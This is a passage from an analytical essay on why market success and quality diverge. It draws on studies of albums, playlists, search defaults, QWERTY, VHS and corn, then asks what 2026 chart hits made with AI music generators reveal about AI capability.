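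Hendricks and Sorensen then built a model in which people buy an album only if they discover it and like it. They estimated that almost everyone hears about a major hit, but only 32 percent of potential buyers hear about an album with median sales. In their data, the most successful debut album, Alanis Morissette's *Jagged Little Pill*, sold about 90 times as many copies as the median one. If everyone had known about each album, it would have sold about 30 times as many.

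Differences in how well people liked the albums account for a factor of 30 in the ratio of 90, and differences in awareness account for the remaining factor of 3, or about a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale. With full awareness, the rapper Coolio's debut would have sold 2.1 million copies instead of about 800,000. The least successful debut would have sold only 2,832 copies instead of 883, because few of the people who heard it wanted it.

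The estimate probably understates the role of awareness in the whole market, because the sample excludes artists who never appeared on a Billboard chart. The model also assumes that a new album does not change how much people like the old one. A fan who loves the second album may come to enjoy the first more, or may want it because her friends now talk about the band. Hendricks and Sorensen tried models that allow for such effects and found that they fitted the pattern of sales less well, but could not rule them out from sales totals alone.

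### Playlists

Streaming services now do much of what radio stations and record shops used to do. *Platforms, Power, and Promotion* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2020) measured how much a place on one of Spotify's own playlists adds to a song's streams. At the end of 2017, Spotify ran the 25 most-followed playlists on its service. The largest, Today's Top Hits, had 18.5 million followers.

Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel measured the effect of Spotify's playlists by looking for abrupt changes in a song's daily streams when a large playlist added or dropped it. Simply comparing songs on and off these playlists would be misleading, because Spotify's editors choose songs they expect to do well and try them out on smaller playlists first. A song's quality does not change overnight, so a sudden change in streams that day must come from the playlist. They estimate that Today's Top Hits adds almost 20 million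 streams to a song, nearly a quarter of the average for songs on that list.

Another playlist, the Global Top 50, automatically includes the 50 most streamed songs of the previous day. Judging by a comparison of songs that just made the list with songs that just missed it, a place added about 3 million streams, or 3.3 percent of the average for songs on the list. Per follower, that is about a quarter of the effect of Today's Top Hits.

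New songs have no earlier streams to compare with, so the study used New Music Friday, a set of weekly playlists that Spotify's editors compile separately for each country. The same song can be near the top in one country and near the bottom in another. First place on the American list added about 14 million streams. These songs are often by unknown artists, so the playlist affects which artists the public discovers.

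The editors' choices also change over time. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2025) studied Spotify's playlists between 2017 and 2020, when the service expanded them and used the extra room to test more songs from independent labels. The independent labels' share of promotion for new music rose from 38 percent in late 2017 to 55 percent in early 2020. Compared with playlists run by the major labels, Spotify's own playlists promoted independent songs more than their later success justified. The major labels' share of Spotify's royalties fell over the same period. Anyone who took that fall as a sign that independent music was getting better would have been misled by the change in promotion.

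### Search engines and default settings

Playlists bring songs to people who might otherwise never hear them, and default settings can similarly bring products to new users by sparing them a decision. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues used a field experiment with American desktop users to test why Google has a much larger share of web searches than Microsoft's Bing. Three of the treatments help to separate the possible reasons.

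In one experiment, requiring some Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. Without the rest of the experiment, this result would have suggested that people use Google because they prefer it and that the effort of switching hardly matters.

The researchers also paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks. Those who accepted had a higher opinion of Bing afterwards, and 33 percent preferred to keep using it. Many of them had evidently underestimated a product they rarely used. The other two thirds still preferred Google, although two weeks may be too short to overcome years of habit.

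For a third group, the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing. Many users never changed it back, though they could have at any time. Allcott and his co-authors attribute this to persistent inattention. In their model, correcting people's beliefs and removing the obstacles to choosing would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points. When software companies bundle AI assistants with other products, it is similarly unclear who would choose the assistants without the default.

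### How large the effects are

The studies measure different things, but most of their results can be expressed as the ratio of success with a push to success without one.

| Push | What it affected | Success with the push, relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| One false positive vote (Muchnik and colleagues) | A comment's final rating | 1.25 |
| A donation to a new Kickstarter project (2014 experiments) | Chance of attracting another donor | 1.8 |
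| 59 initial signatures instead of 5 (van de Rijt and colleagues) | One-time signers of a petition | 1.7 |
| First appearance on the bestseller list (Sorensen) | A year's sales | About 1.04, or 1.17 for a first novel |
| A second album (Hendricks and Sorensen) | Weekly sales of the first album | 1.4 to 1.55 |
| A place on Today's Top Hits (Aguiar and Waldfogel) | A song's total streams | About 1.3 |

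Each push less than doubled success. By comparison, debut albums at the 90th percentile in Hendricks and Sorensen's sample sold more than 100 times as many copies in their first year as those at the 10th. A typical push is far too small to turn an unpopular album into a bestseller.

A push that multiplies use by 1.3 is large enough to change the order of products that are close together. If one song would get 50 million streams on its merits and another 45 million, such a push to the second would take it to 58.5 million, ahead of the first.

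Real products can also get several boosts at once. If the effects multiply, a song that gains a factor of 1.3 from a playlist, 1.5 from a successful follow-up and 1.7 from visible popularity will be about 3.3 times as successful as it would have been without them. No study in the table tested such combinations. The gifts in the experiments were also tiny compared with a company's advertising budget, and the effect of Oprah Winfrey's choice suggests that the strongest publicity has much larger effects.

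### Pushes that fade and pushes that last

Adoption snowballs only if each new customer brings in at least one more on average. If each customer brings in m others on average, and m is less than one, then giving a product one customer eventually yields 1/(1 − m) customers in total. If m is 0.5, one customer becomes two. The petitions were far below that, with each signature producing about 0.006 more.

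The sales boost from the bestseller list also came in a single week, after which sales resumed their usual decline from a somewhat higher level. These results and the diminishing returns on Kickstarter agree with van de Rijt's finding that the more appealing option tends to recover after a poor start.

However, a market may close before it can recover. Almost three quarters of the novels in Sorensen's data had their highest weekly sales within four weeks of release, and shops may remove slow sellers after as little as a week. A book that sells poorly in its first month because of bad luck has little chance to catch up, even if readers would eventually have liked it.

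Hendricks and Sorensen estimate that over the four years after its first year, a typical debut album recovered only 25 percent of the sales it had lost because people did not know about it. Artists who later had a major hit typically recovered 45 percent. A record label may also drop an artist whose first album sells modestly, so there is no later hit to revive the album's sales.

The effect of a default can last longer than any of these pushes because it doesn't depend on customers influencing one another. The search engine users who kept Bing after the researchers changed their settings just hadn't changed them back, and they could leave them that way for years. A company that pays to be the default may hold a steady market share for as long as it keeps paying, even if a third of its users would prefer the rival after using it for two weeks.

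## Historical cases of success without superiority and superiority without success

The experiments lasted weeks or months, and most of the pushes in them were small. Historical markets ran for decades, but each ran only once. People also remember cases because they are striking, so the number of well-known cases may not show how often the worse product won. If last century had a thousand product markets, textbooks might tell ten such stories whether the worse product won in ten of those markets or in three hundred.

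Historical cases are most useful when someone has measured a product's merit separately from its sales. Economists still disagree about whether anyone did this properly in the most famous case.

### The QWERTY keyboard

Most English-language keyboards use the QWERTY layout. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, worked it out in the early 1870s for a typewriter whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The arms maker Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873.

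The economic historian Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the QWERTY layout outlived its purpose through an accident of timing. At the start of the 1880s, American offices had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers were already building typewriters without typebars, some with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. But touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers adapted it to the Remington's QWERTY keyboard.

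From then on, three forces favoured QWERTY. Offices wanted machines that typists could already use, and learners wanted the layout that most offices had. Training and hiring became cheaper as one layout spread. Manufacturers could also change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily switch layouts. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too. David compared the process to the Pólya urn.

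David's claim that the market had chosen badly also depended on the existence of a better keyboard. He cited the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s and US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise too early "on the wrong system".

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's keyboard. They summarised their case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their average speed rose 75 percent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and gained 28 percent. The Navy's report did not explain how it chose either group. It also compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group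 but averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself.

In 1956 Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University ran a more careful test for the US government. Ten typists trained for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, who improved faster. Two smaller studies in the 1970s found that after about 100 hours on Dvorak, typists reached 97.6 percent and 102.6 percent of their former QWERTY speed.

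These tests help an employer decide whether to retrain people who already type, but they are weaker evidence about which layout would be better for a beginner. Dvorak claimed that students learned his keyboard faster, but he compared children at a university's laboratory school with pupils at ordinary high schools. Strong's result is even compatible with lock-in, since lock-in means that switching is no longer worthwhile for typists who already use QWERTY.

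The remaining disagreement is about small differences in typing speed. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, points out that ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found Dvorak 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent faster than QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis see no clear advantage in such numbers, but Kay argues that a keyboard with a lead of this size should normally win a market with no barriers to adoption.

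A rough calculation shows how both could be right. A typist who works eight hours a day and becomes 6.2 percent faster saves 28 minutes a day, and so recovers the 100 hours spent retraining after about 214 working days. At 2.3 percent, this takes about 556 days. An employer whose typists often change jobs might sensibly refuse to retrain them, even if each would have been slightly better off learning Dvorak in the first place.

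Kay argues that Sholes designed QWERTY deliberately, so that neighbouring typebars carried letters that seldom occur together in English. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, describe a test of this on Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words. On the early machine, consecutive letters in the text fell on neighbouring typebars 146 times with QWERTY, and would have done so 2,358 times with Dvorak. Yasuoka and Yasuoka, in *On the Prehistory of QWERTY*, instead trace the layout to the needs of people who received Morse messages, and dismiss as nonsense the popular story that it was designed to slow typists down. On either account, QWERTY suited its first users, but that doesn't show that it suits people who type on computers.

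Galbraith and Kay think QWERTY's success reflects its merits. They find that it makes good use of alternating hands, which speeds up typing, and they note that almost nobody changes layouts even though software now makes switching easy. The lack of switching is weaker evidence than it looks, because users would still have to relearn how to type, and the search engine experiment showed that many people leave a default alone whether or not they prefer it.

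David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objected to the same kind of reasoning. He argued that economists who treat a firm's failure to switch as proof that no better keyboard exists have assumed that markets correct their mistakes. He also asked why only the critics of markets should have to measure the loss, when nobody had shown it to be small. By then he presented the keyboard as a useful illustration of how history can matter, without claiming that it was typical.

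Kay, in *QWERTY and the Search for Optimality*, cites a 2009 laboratory study by Hossain and Morgan in which people repeatedly chose between competing platforms and never got stuck on the inefficient one. But the participants didn't have years of habit to unlearn. The evidence for a much better keyboard has been discredited, but nobody has ruled out that a slightly better one lost to QWERTY. QWERTY's near-total market share is consistent with its being the best layout, a close second, or the one that people learned first.

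### VHS and Betamax

Sony launched its Betamax home video recorder in 1975, and JVC followed with the incompatible VHS format in 1976. Betamax vanished within about fifteen years. Many people remember it as the better machine, and Arthur used the contest as an example of lock-in.

Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, compared Betamax and VHS model by model. Betamax may have had the better picture, and Sony was first with several features, including a wireless remote control and high-fidelity sound. VHS recorded for longer. The first Betamax recorded for one hour and the first VHS machine for two, enough for most films. Sony reached two hours five months later, but by then the American company RCA had asked for a recorder that could tape a football game. Matsushita, JVC's parent company, assigned 70 engineers to the task and doubled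 the VHS time to four hours within two months. Sony did not catch up until 1979. On most other points the companies matched each other within months, and Cusumano and colleagues conclude that neither format held a lasting advantage in features, price or picture quality.

The formats differed far more in distribution. Sony went ahead with its own design before seeking partners, turned away Hitachi as a licensee, and refused to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names. JVC worked hard to recruit partners and let them help develop the format. By 1978 the VHS group had about two thirds of Japan's capacity to make video recorders. Film rental reinforced VHS's lead in the 1980s, because shops stocked the format most customers owned and new customers bought the format the shops stocked.

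| Year | Betamax machines made (thousands) | VHS machines made (thousands) | Betamax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 61% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 40% |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 34% |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 28% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 20% |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 4% |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 0.3% |

The production figures collected by Cusumano and colleagues also show that a growing number of customers can be misleading. Yearly output of Betamax machines rose every year from 1976 to 1984, almost 35-fold in total, but the whole market was growing faster. Anyone who followed only Betamax output would have thought the product was thriving until just before it collapsed.

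Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, estimated how much of the VHS lead over Betamax in the United States came from network effects. Depending on the year, they explained at least 70.3 to 86.8 percent of the logarithm of the ratio of VHS to Betamax sales between 1981 and 1988. If VHS outsold Betamax four to one, for example, all other factors together would account for a lead of only about 1.5 to 1 at the low end of that range and 1.2 to 1 at the high end. Park found that in the early 1980s the network advantage came mainly from the expectation that VHS would grow faster, so buyers' expectations helped VHS win.

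But VHS's lead over Betamax may have been reversible. In the simulations in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (Park, 2004), there was no critical mass of users beyond which VHS was certain to win. Betamax's backers did fight back, but the effect was only temporary.

VHS and Betamax were similar products, each better at something, and VHS, which had more allies, won. The case is therefore a poor example of a worse product winning by luck. The victory owed much to JVC's negotiators and Matsushita's factories, and it is very weak evidence of which machine recorded television better.

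### Internet Explorer and Netscape

In early 1996 most people browsed the web with Netscape Navigator. Microsoft had released its own browser, Internet Explorer, the previous summer. By late 1998 the two had roughly equal shares, and a few years later Internet Explorer had more than 90 percent.

Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away and included it with Windows, the operating system on nearly all personal computers. It also made deals with internet providers, notably America Online, which made Internet Explorer its standard browser in return for a place on the Windows desktop. But the browser was also improving. The first two versions were plainly weaker than Netscape Navigator and won few users, even though Microsoft distributed them widely. Reviewers thought the third version competitive, and many preferred the fourth. In their 1999 book *Winners, Losers & Microsoft*, Liebowitz and Margolis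 compared magazine reviews with market shares and argued that Internet Explorer gained ground when it became the better browser.

The economist Franklin Fisher, a witness for the US government in its antitrust case against Microsoft, compared customers of different internet providers. Internet Explorer's share among subscribers to AOL and its sister service CompuServe had passed 80 percent by the summer of 1998. Among customers of providers that had not agreed to favour it, its share was about 30 percent. The browser was the same for both groups, so its quality alone can't explain the gap. The comparison is imperfect, though, because AOL's customers were often newcomers to the internet and may have been less inclined to install a rival.

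Timothy Bresnahan and Pai-Ling Yin (2005), in *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice*, studied how quickly users took up new versions of Internet Explorer and Netscape Navigator, and found that bundling with new computers mattered more than technical improvement. Both seem to have been necessary, since bundling did little for a bad browser and a good one would have spread much more slowly without it. Internet Explorer's rising market share therefore showed that it had become good enough to keep, not that it was better than Navigator.

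### The same book under another name

Browsers and video recorders change from year to year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the product from that of its promotion. When someone reveals that a famous novelist wrote a book under a pseudonym, only the name attached to the text changes.

J. K. Rowling, the author of the Harry Potter books, published the detective novel *The Cuckoo's Calling* in April 2013 under the name Robert Galbraith. Reviewers liked it, but British readers bought only about 1,500 hardback copies in the three months before *The Sunday Times* identified her as the author. Rowling later put the total at 8,500 English-language copies, counting hardbacks, ebooks, audiobooks and library copies. Within a day of the news, the book topped Amazon's bestseller list, and the publisher ordered a reprint of 140,000 copies.

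Stephen King published several novels as Richard Bachman. According to his essay *Why I Was Bachman* (1985), Bachman's *Thinner* sold 28,000 copies while readers thought Bachman was a real person, and 280,000 once they knew he was King. This tenfold increase is much larger than the effect of any push in the field experiments.

Doris Lessing, who later won the Nobel Prize in Literature, used a pseudonym partly to show how publishers treat unknown writers. Her own British publisher, Jonathan Cape, rejected *The Diary of a Good Neighbour*, which another house published in 1983 under the name Jane Somers. The book sold a few thousand copies in hardback. Lessing revealed that she was the author in 1984, and the two Somers novels were reissued in one volume under her own name.

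The sales increases do not measure the effect of a name alone. Newspapers around the world reported the Rowling story, which gave the book enormous publicity, and some buyers must have wanted a curiosity more than a detective novel. A famous name is also more than luck, because readers who enjoyed ten of King's books have good reason to expect to enjoy an eleventh, much as audiences in MacDonald's model learn about performers from their records. But that evidence comes from the author's other books, and revealing the name did not change the text of this one. An observer judging the quality of *Thinner* from its sales would have reached a different answer before the reveal than after it.

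### Hybrid corn

A clearly better technology can spread slowly, so that early adoption figures make it look worse than it is. Hybrid corn, produced by crossing inbred lines, typically yielded 15 to 20 percent more than older varieties. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches asked why farmers in some American states adopted it years before farmers in others.

He described each state's adoption with an S-shaped logistic curve:

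share of corn land planted with hybrids = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time in years, K is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, b sets the speed, and a sets the starting date. Adoption takes 4.4/b years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling, which was about four years in Iowa. By 1940, Iowa farmers planted hybrids on roughly 90 percent of their corn land, while Alabama farmers planted almost none.

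Hybrid corn got a late start in the South mainly because nobody was selling southern farmers suitable seed. A hybrid bred for Iowa does badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and seed companies went first to where they expected the largest sales. Someone comparing the two states in 1940 might have concluded instead that hybrid corn didn't work in the South, or that southern farmers were backward.

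Differences in starting dates can cause large differences in adoption. Suppose two regions have the same ceiling of 100 percent and the same b of 1, but seed reaches the second region eight years later. When adoption is at 90 percent in the first region, it is at 0.3 percent in the second, even though the seed is equally good for both.

Once seed was available, adoption figures became more informative. Griliches found that the speed and ceiling of adoption depended largely on how much a farmer stood to gain, which varied with the yield improvement and the amount of corn on a typical farm. So the slow spread in parts of the South did reflect smaller benefits there. But the level of adoption at any one date depended both on these benefits and on when the seed companies had arrived.

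### Electric motors in factories

Factories could buy electric motors long before they could use them well. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) compares the slow adoption of electric motors to the slow effect of computers on productivity. Public power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. Around 1900, electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the power driving machinery in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1920.

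In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many of the first factories to electrify put a motor where the engine had been, or used one motor for each group of machines. They saved some fuel but kept the shafts, the belts and the tall buildings that housed them. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, switch off idle ones and build lighter, single-storey factories.

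Taking full advantage of electric motors meant rebuilding the factory, which few owners wanted to do while the old one still made money. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and engineers and architects had to learn how to design the new plants. Growing industries moved first because they were putting up new buildings anyway. An observer in 1900 could reasonably have inferred from the motor's 5 percent share of factory power that it offered little advantage over a steam engine. This was nearly true for existing factories, but it underestimated what the motor could do in a factory designed around it. People who study firms' slow uptake of AI often cite this history, but it doesn't show whether a technology that spreads slowly today will prove as useful as the electric motor or is just a disappointing product.

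### How often adoption and merit separate

The strongest of these cases show that the gap between adoption and merit can be large. Identical text sold ten times as well under another name, and farmers in one state planted almost none of a type of corn that covered 90 percent of the corn land in another. These cases don't show how often such gaps occur, and the most cited cases, QWERTY and video recorders, were contests between products of similar merit.

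To estimate how often the better product loses, we need a sample of markets that weren't chosen for their surprising outcomes. Tellis, Yin and Niraj came closer to this by studying historical data on 19 categories of high-technology products, using published reviews to judge quality. They found that both quality and network effects influenced market share, and that when the market leader changed, the new leader had usually overtaken the old one in quality first. This is better evidence than any single anecdote, and it suggests that much worse products rarely lead such markets for long. But reviewers mostly test products that already have a publisher or distributor. The data would therefore leave out a better program that never reached the shops because publishers turned it down, as Lessing's own publisher did with her novel.

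## AI-made songs and books on the charts

AI researchers have used music charts and bestseller lists as yardsticks for AI since at least 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers about when AI would reach 32 milestones, two of which were commercial. One was to "compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40", and the system had to deliver the complete song as an audio file. The other was to write a piece of fiction, long or short, that was "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list".

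The combined forecast gave the song an even chance within 11.4 years, or by late 2027, and the bestseller an even chance by 2049. Only 38 researchers answered about the song and 27 about the book, and they disagreed widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists some of their answers. The even-chance dates ranged from 2 to 50 years away for a Top 40 song, among 20 researchers, and from 10 to 90 years away for the bestseller, among 15.

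Researchers in later surveys expected the bestseller much sooner. The Decoder gives a date of around 2038 for the 2022 survey and around 2030 for the 2023 survey, so the expected wait fell from about 16 years to about 7. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers. They gave many tasks, including the Top 40 song, at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years.

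The survey questions were about ability, not sales. In the 2023 survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, even if none of them wanted to. A system could therefore meet the music milestone without a song on the chart. A song on the chart might also not meet the milestone, because a person might have done part of the work.

"Good enough" is also vague, because no song is certain to chart. In the bell-curve model, even an outstanding product usually fails, and a mediocre one occasionally succeeds. To call a song good enough for the Top 40, a judge would have to decide how often it should chart if the same market ran many times. Another milestone in the surveys avoids this problem by requiring a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. A researcher can test that with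 a few listeners and no market.

### "Rubberz"

On 5 June 2026 the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin released "Rubberz", a 1980s-style synth-pop song with vaguely British vocals. He already had an audience. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports that he was a longtime member of Shoreline Mafia, a rap crew that had great regional success a few years earlier, and that the song was popular within a week.

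Some listeners suspected from early snippets that AI made "Rubberz", but Fenix Flexin and his producer, Purps On The Beat, denied it. By August the song had more than 35 million Spotify plays and had reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, according to *杀入Billboard* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. At the end of November ifeng still gave the song's position as 58.

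Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) reports that in late July the producer Medasin published videos arguing that an AI music generator called Treblo had made all of "Rubberz". He reproduced the vocal style with Treblo, showed that the lyrics Treblo wrote kept returning to the same themes, and pointed out that the file name of one snippet of the song contained "Sonauto", Treblo's former name. Fenix Flexin replied with a video of the song's separate vocal and instrumental tracks. Medasin then showed how easily software can split a finished song into such tracks, and the rapper deleted his video.

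On 3 August Treblo released a tool that detects songs made with its own software. Stereogum ran "Rubberz" through it and got the result "Very likely Treblo". Treblo says the tool's false alarm rate is below one in 10,000. Ryan Tremblay, one of the company's founders, said that somebody had apparently found the sound with Treblo's model, and he called its popularity exciting.

A few days later Fenix Flexin acknowledged using AI but maintained that it had nothing to do with the recording process, according to *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* (Catlin, 2026). Medasin thinks the rapper layered his own voice over Treblo's output to make the song look like his. If Medasin is right, Treblo made nearly everything on a Hot 100 song, and "Rubberz" comes close to the milestone in the surveys. If Fenix Flexin is right, AI did much less. The file name and the detector result support Medasin's account,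 but the chart position is consistent with both accounts.

Even if Medasin's account is right, somebody chose this song from among Treblo's outputs, and nobody has published how many there were. Treblo's free version has no credit system or daily limit. According to ifeng, this encourages users to combine unusual styles and generate repeatedly until they get something distinctive. It also reports that users generally prefer Suno for polished vocals and mixing, while Treblo's results are more surprising but less consistent.

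A chart entry is poor evidence of which tool is more capable. The first confirmed AI song on the Hot 100 came from a four-person company whose tool is less consistent than the market leader's. In the imaginary case of music generators A and B, the less reliable one also produced the best song once each had made a thousand.

Fenix Flexin's name brought the song some of its first listeners, and the argument about AI probably brought more. Nobody released the same recording under an unknown name, so we can't tell how large these effects were. They could be large, since Stephen King's *Thinner* sold ten times as well once readers knew he had written it. Still, curiosity and an existing audience probably don't fully explain 35 million plays. Stereogum's reviewer thought the song "genuinely terrible", but many people evidently enjoyed it.

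### "The Adult I Dreamed Of"

The Korean ballad that topped Melon in November had a slower start. "The Adult I Dreamed Of" came out on 23 June 2026 under the project name MEOMURU. Pyo reports that its makers, Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk, had written songs for well-known Korean singers, but that MEOMURU had no established fans or television promotion.

The song spread as background music in short videos on Instagram and YouTube. In September it topped YouTube's daily chart of popular music videos in Korea. By 14 October it was number three on Melon, according to The Straits Times' *AI-assisted song climbs South Korean charts* (2026). It reached number one on 13 November, almost five months after its release, and was still there on 25 November. Four days later it won a television music show with only one point from advance voting by viewers, The Korea Daily reports, which suggests that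 it won through ordinary streaming rather than the support of an organised fan club.

This slow climb is better evidence of appeal than a high first-week position would be. A famous group's fans can put a song near the top on the day of its release, before anyone else has heard it. MEOMURU's song kept gaining listeners, and in van de Rijt's analysis a growing share of new customers is a sign of quality. But copying also helped, because people who make short videos reuse clips that are already popular, and listeners try the songs at the top of a chart. The recording was the same in June as in November, so anyone who judged Suno by the song's popularity would have rated Suno much lower in the first weeks.

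It is also unclear how much of the song's appeal came from Suno. The Korea Times attributes its popularity, especially among listeners in their thirties and forties, partly to the human-written lyrics, which contrast childhood ideas of adulthood with the reality. The duo also refined the melody and chords and corrected the AI vocals' unnatural Korean pronunciation. For their next single, released on 26 November, human musicians recorded the guitars, bass and backing vocals, and the work took about a month.

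The music critic Park Hee-a told The Korea Times that the song's number-one ranking meant the public could no longer distinguish AI music from human music. A chart position can't establish that, because listeners may have known how the song was made and not minded. MEOMURU had disclosed the AI vocals in the album description, although Melon put no AI label on the song.

The ballad is still the best evidence among the charting songs that AI can supply the melody, arrangement and voice of a major hit, because neither fame nor a marketing campaign explains its success.

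### Small charts and a familiar song

Some earlier AI successes were on much smaller charts. "Walk My Walk", by a virtual country singer called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in 2025. That chart counts downloads, which few people still buy. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) reports that a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on it.

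A thousand buyers is about one American in 340,000. Reaching number one takes more buyers than that, but a song can do well on a sales chart because a small, enthusiastic group likes it, even if almost nobody else has heard it. The headline "AI song tops Billboard country chart" suggests a much larger audience.

Xania Monet, a virtual R&B singer, also topped one of Billboard's digital sales charts in 2025. As with MEOMURU, a person writes the lyrics and chooses what to release. Monet's creator, Telisha Jones, uses Suno to turn her own lyrics into songs.

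An Australian producer recorded a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums. Rock 102's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it peaked at number two on the national top 20 in May and was still fourth in late August, after 16 weeks in the top 20. This was a broader success than Breaking Rust's, but Madonna's version was already a hit, and most listeners knew the tune before they heard the new one. The chart position is evidence that AI can produce vocals and drums that people will listen to for months, but not that it can write a song.

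### What each case shows

The table separates the AI's part in each song from other possible causes of its success.

| Song and best position | What AI made | What people contributed | Distribution and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rubberz": 58 on the Hot 100 | Nearly everything, according to Medasin; nothing in the recording process, according to Fenix Flexin | Choosing the song, and perhaps extra vocals | A known rapper's audience, and publicity from the dispute |
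| "The Adult I Dreamed Of": 1 on Melon | Melody, arrangement and vocals | Concept, lyrics and corrections | Short videos, then a high chart position |
| "Like a Prayer" remake: 2 in Australia | Vocals and drums | The original song and the production | A tune that most listeners already knew |
| "Walk My Walk": 1 on a country downloads chart | Vocals and music | Not clear | A chart that takes few sales to enter |

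The evidence of wide appeal tends to be weaker when it is clearer that AI did most of the work. "Rubberz" may be an exception, but only if Medasin's account is right. Human involvement also seems normal among people who want listeners for their AI music. The Sonic Intelligence Academy, which runs its own chart of AI songs, received 1,743 submissions between April and August 2026, and SIQA (2026) classes 86 percent of them as involving meaningful human creative work. This is weak evidence because the creators described their own contributions and had reason to emphasise them.

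The table doesn't measure luck, because each song came out only once, but we can estimate how many songs had a chance to chart by luck.

### Ninety thousand songs a day

The streaming service Deezer uses its own detector to count AI music. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

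If each track has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit among a month's 2,700,000 uploads is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^2,700,000, or about 93 percent. The next table gives the results for lower chances and for a year at the same upload rate.

| Chance that one track becomes a hit | At least one hit in a month | At least one hit in a year | Expected hits in a year |
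|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 93% | almost 100% | 33 |
| 1 in 10 million | 24% | 96% | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 2.7% | 28% | 0.3 |

With 33 million AI tracks a year, an AI song on the charts is no surprise, even if almost all of them fail. The number of hits is more informative than the existence of one. "Rubberz" is the only confirmed AI-generated song on the Hot 100 so far, and one hit a year would be a rate of about one in 33 million.

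For comparison, suppose that 500 new human-made songs enter the Hot 100 each year, and that about as many human-made tracks are uploaded as AI-made ones. The human rate is then about one in 66,000, or 500 times as high. This ratio doesn't measure relative quality, because record companies promote most of the songs that reach the Hot 100, and most of their singers already have fans. Some AI songs may also have charted without anyone noticing. Many people who upload AI tracks in bulk make no effort to choose good ones.

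Many AI-generated tracks may not be meant for listeners. Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. The fraud is meant to collect royalties, so the quality of the music hardly matters. If 85 percent were still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would be between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams.

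That tiny share is also a confounded measure of quality. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so people who might like them are less likely to come across them. Much of the listening on any streaming service also goes to older songs made without AI. The figures show that the typical AI upload attracts almost no listeners, but they are weak evidence about the best song a skilled user could make with the same software.

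A single person can also generate many songs cheaply. According to ifeng, developers who exceed their monthly allowance pay Treblo six cents a song. A million songs would cost about $60,000 at that price, and if each had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit would be 63 percent. A songwriter who listens to 300 drafts and releases the best one probably has much better odds than one in a million. Most of the improvement would come from the songwriter's judgment, although Suno or Treblo would still have to produce a draft worth choosing.

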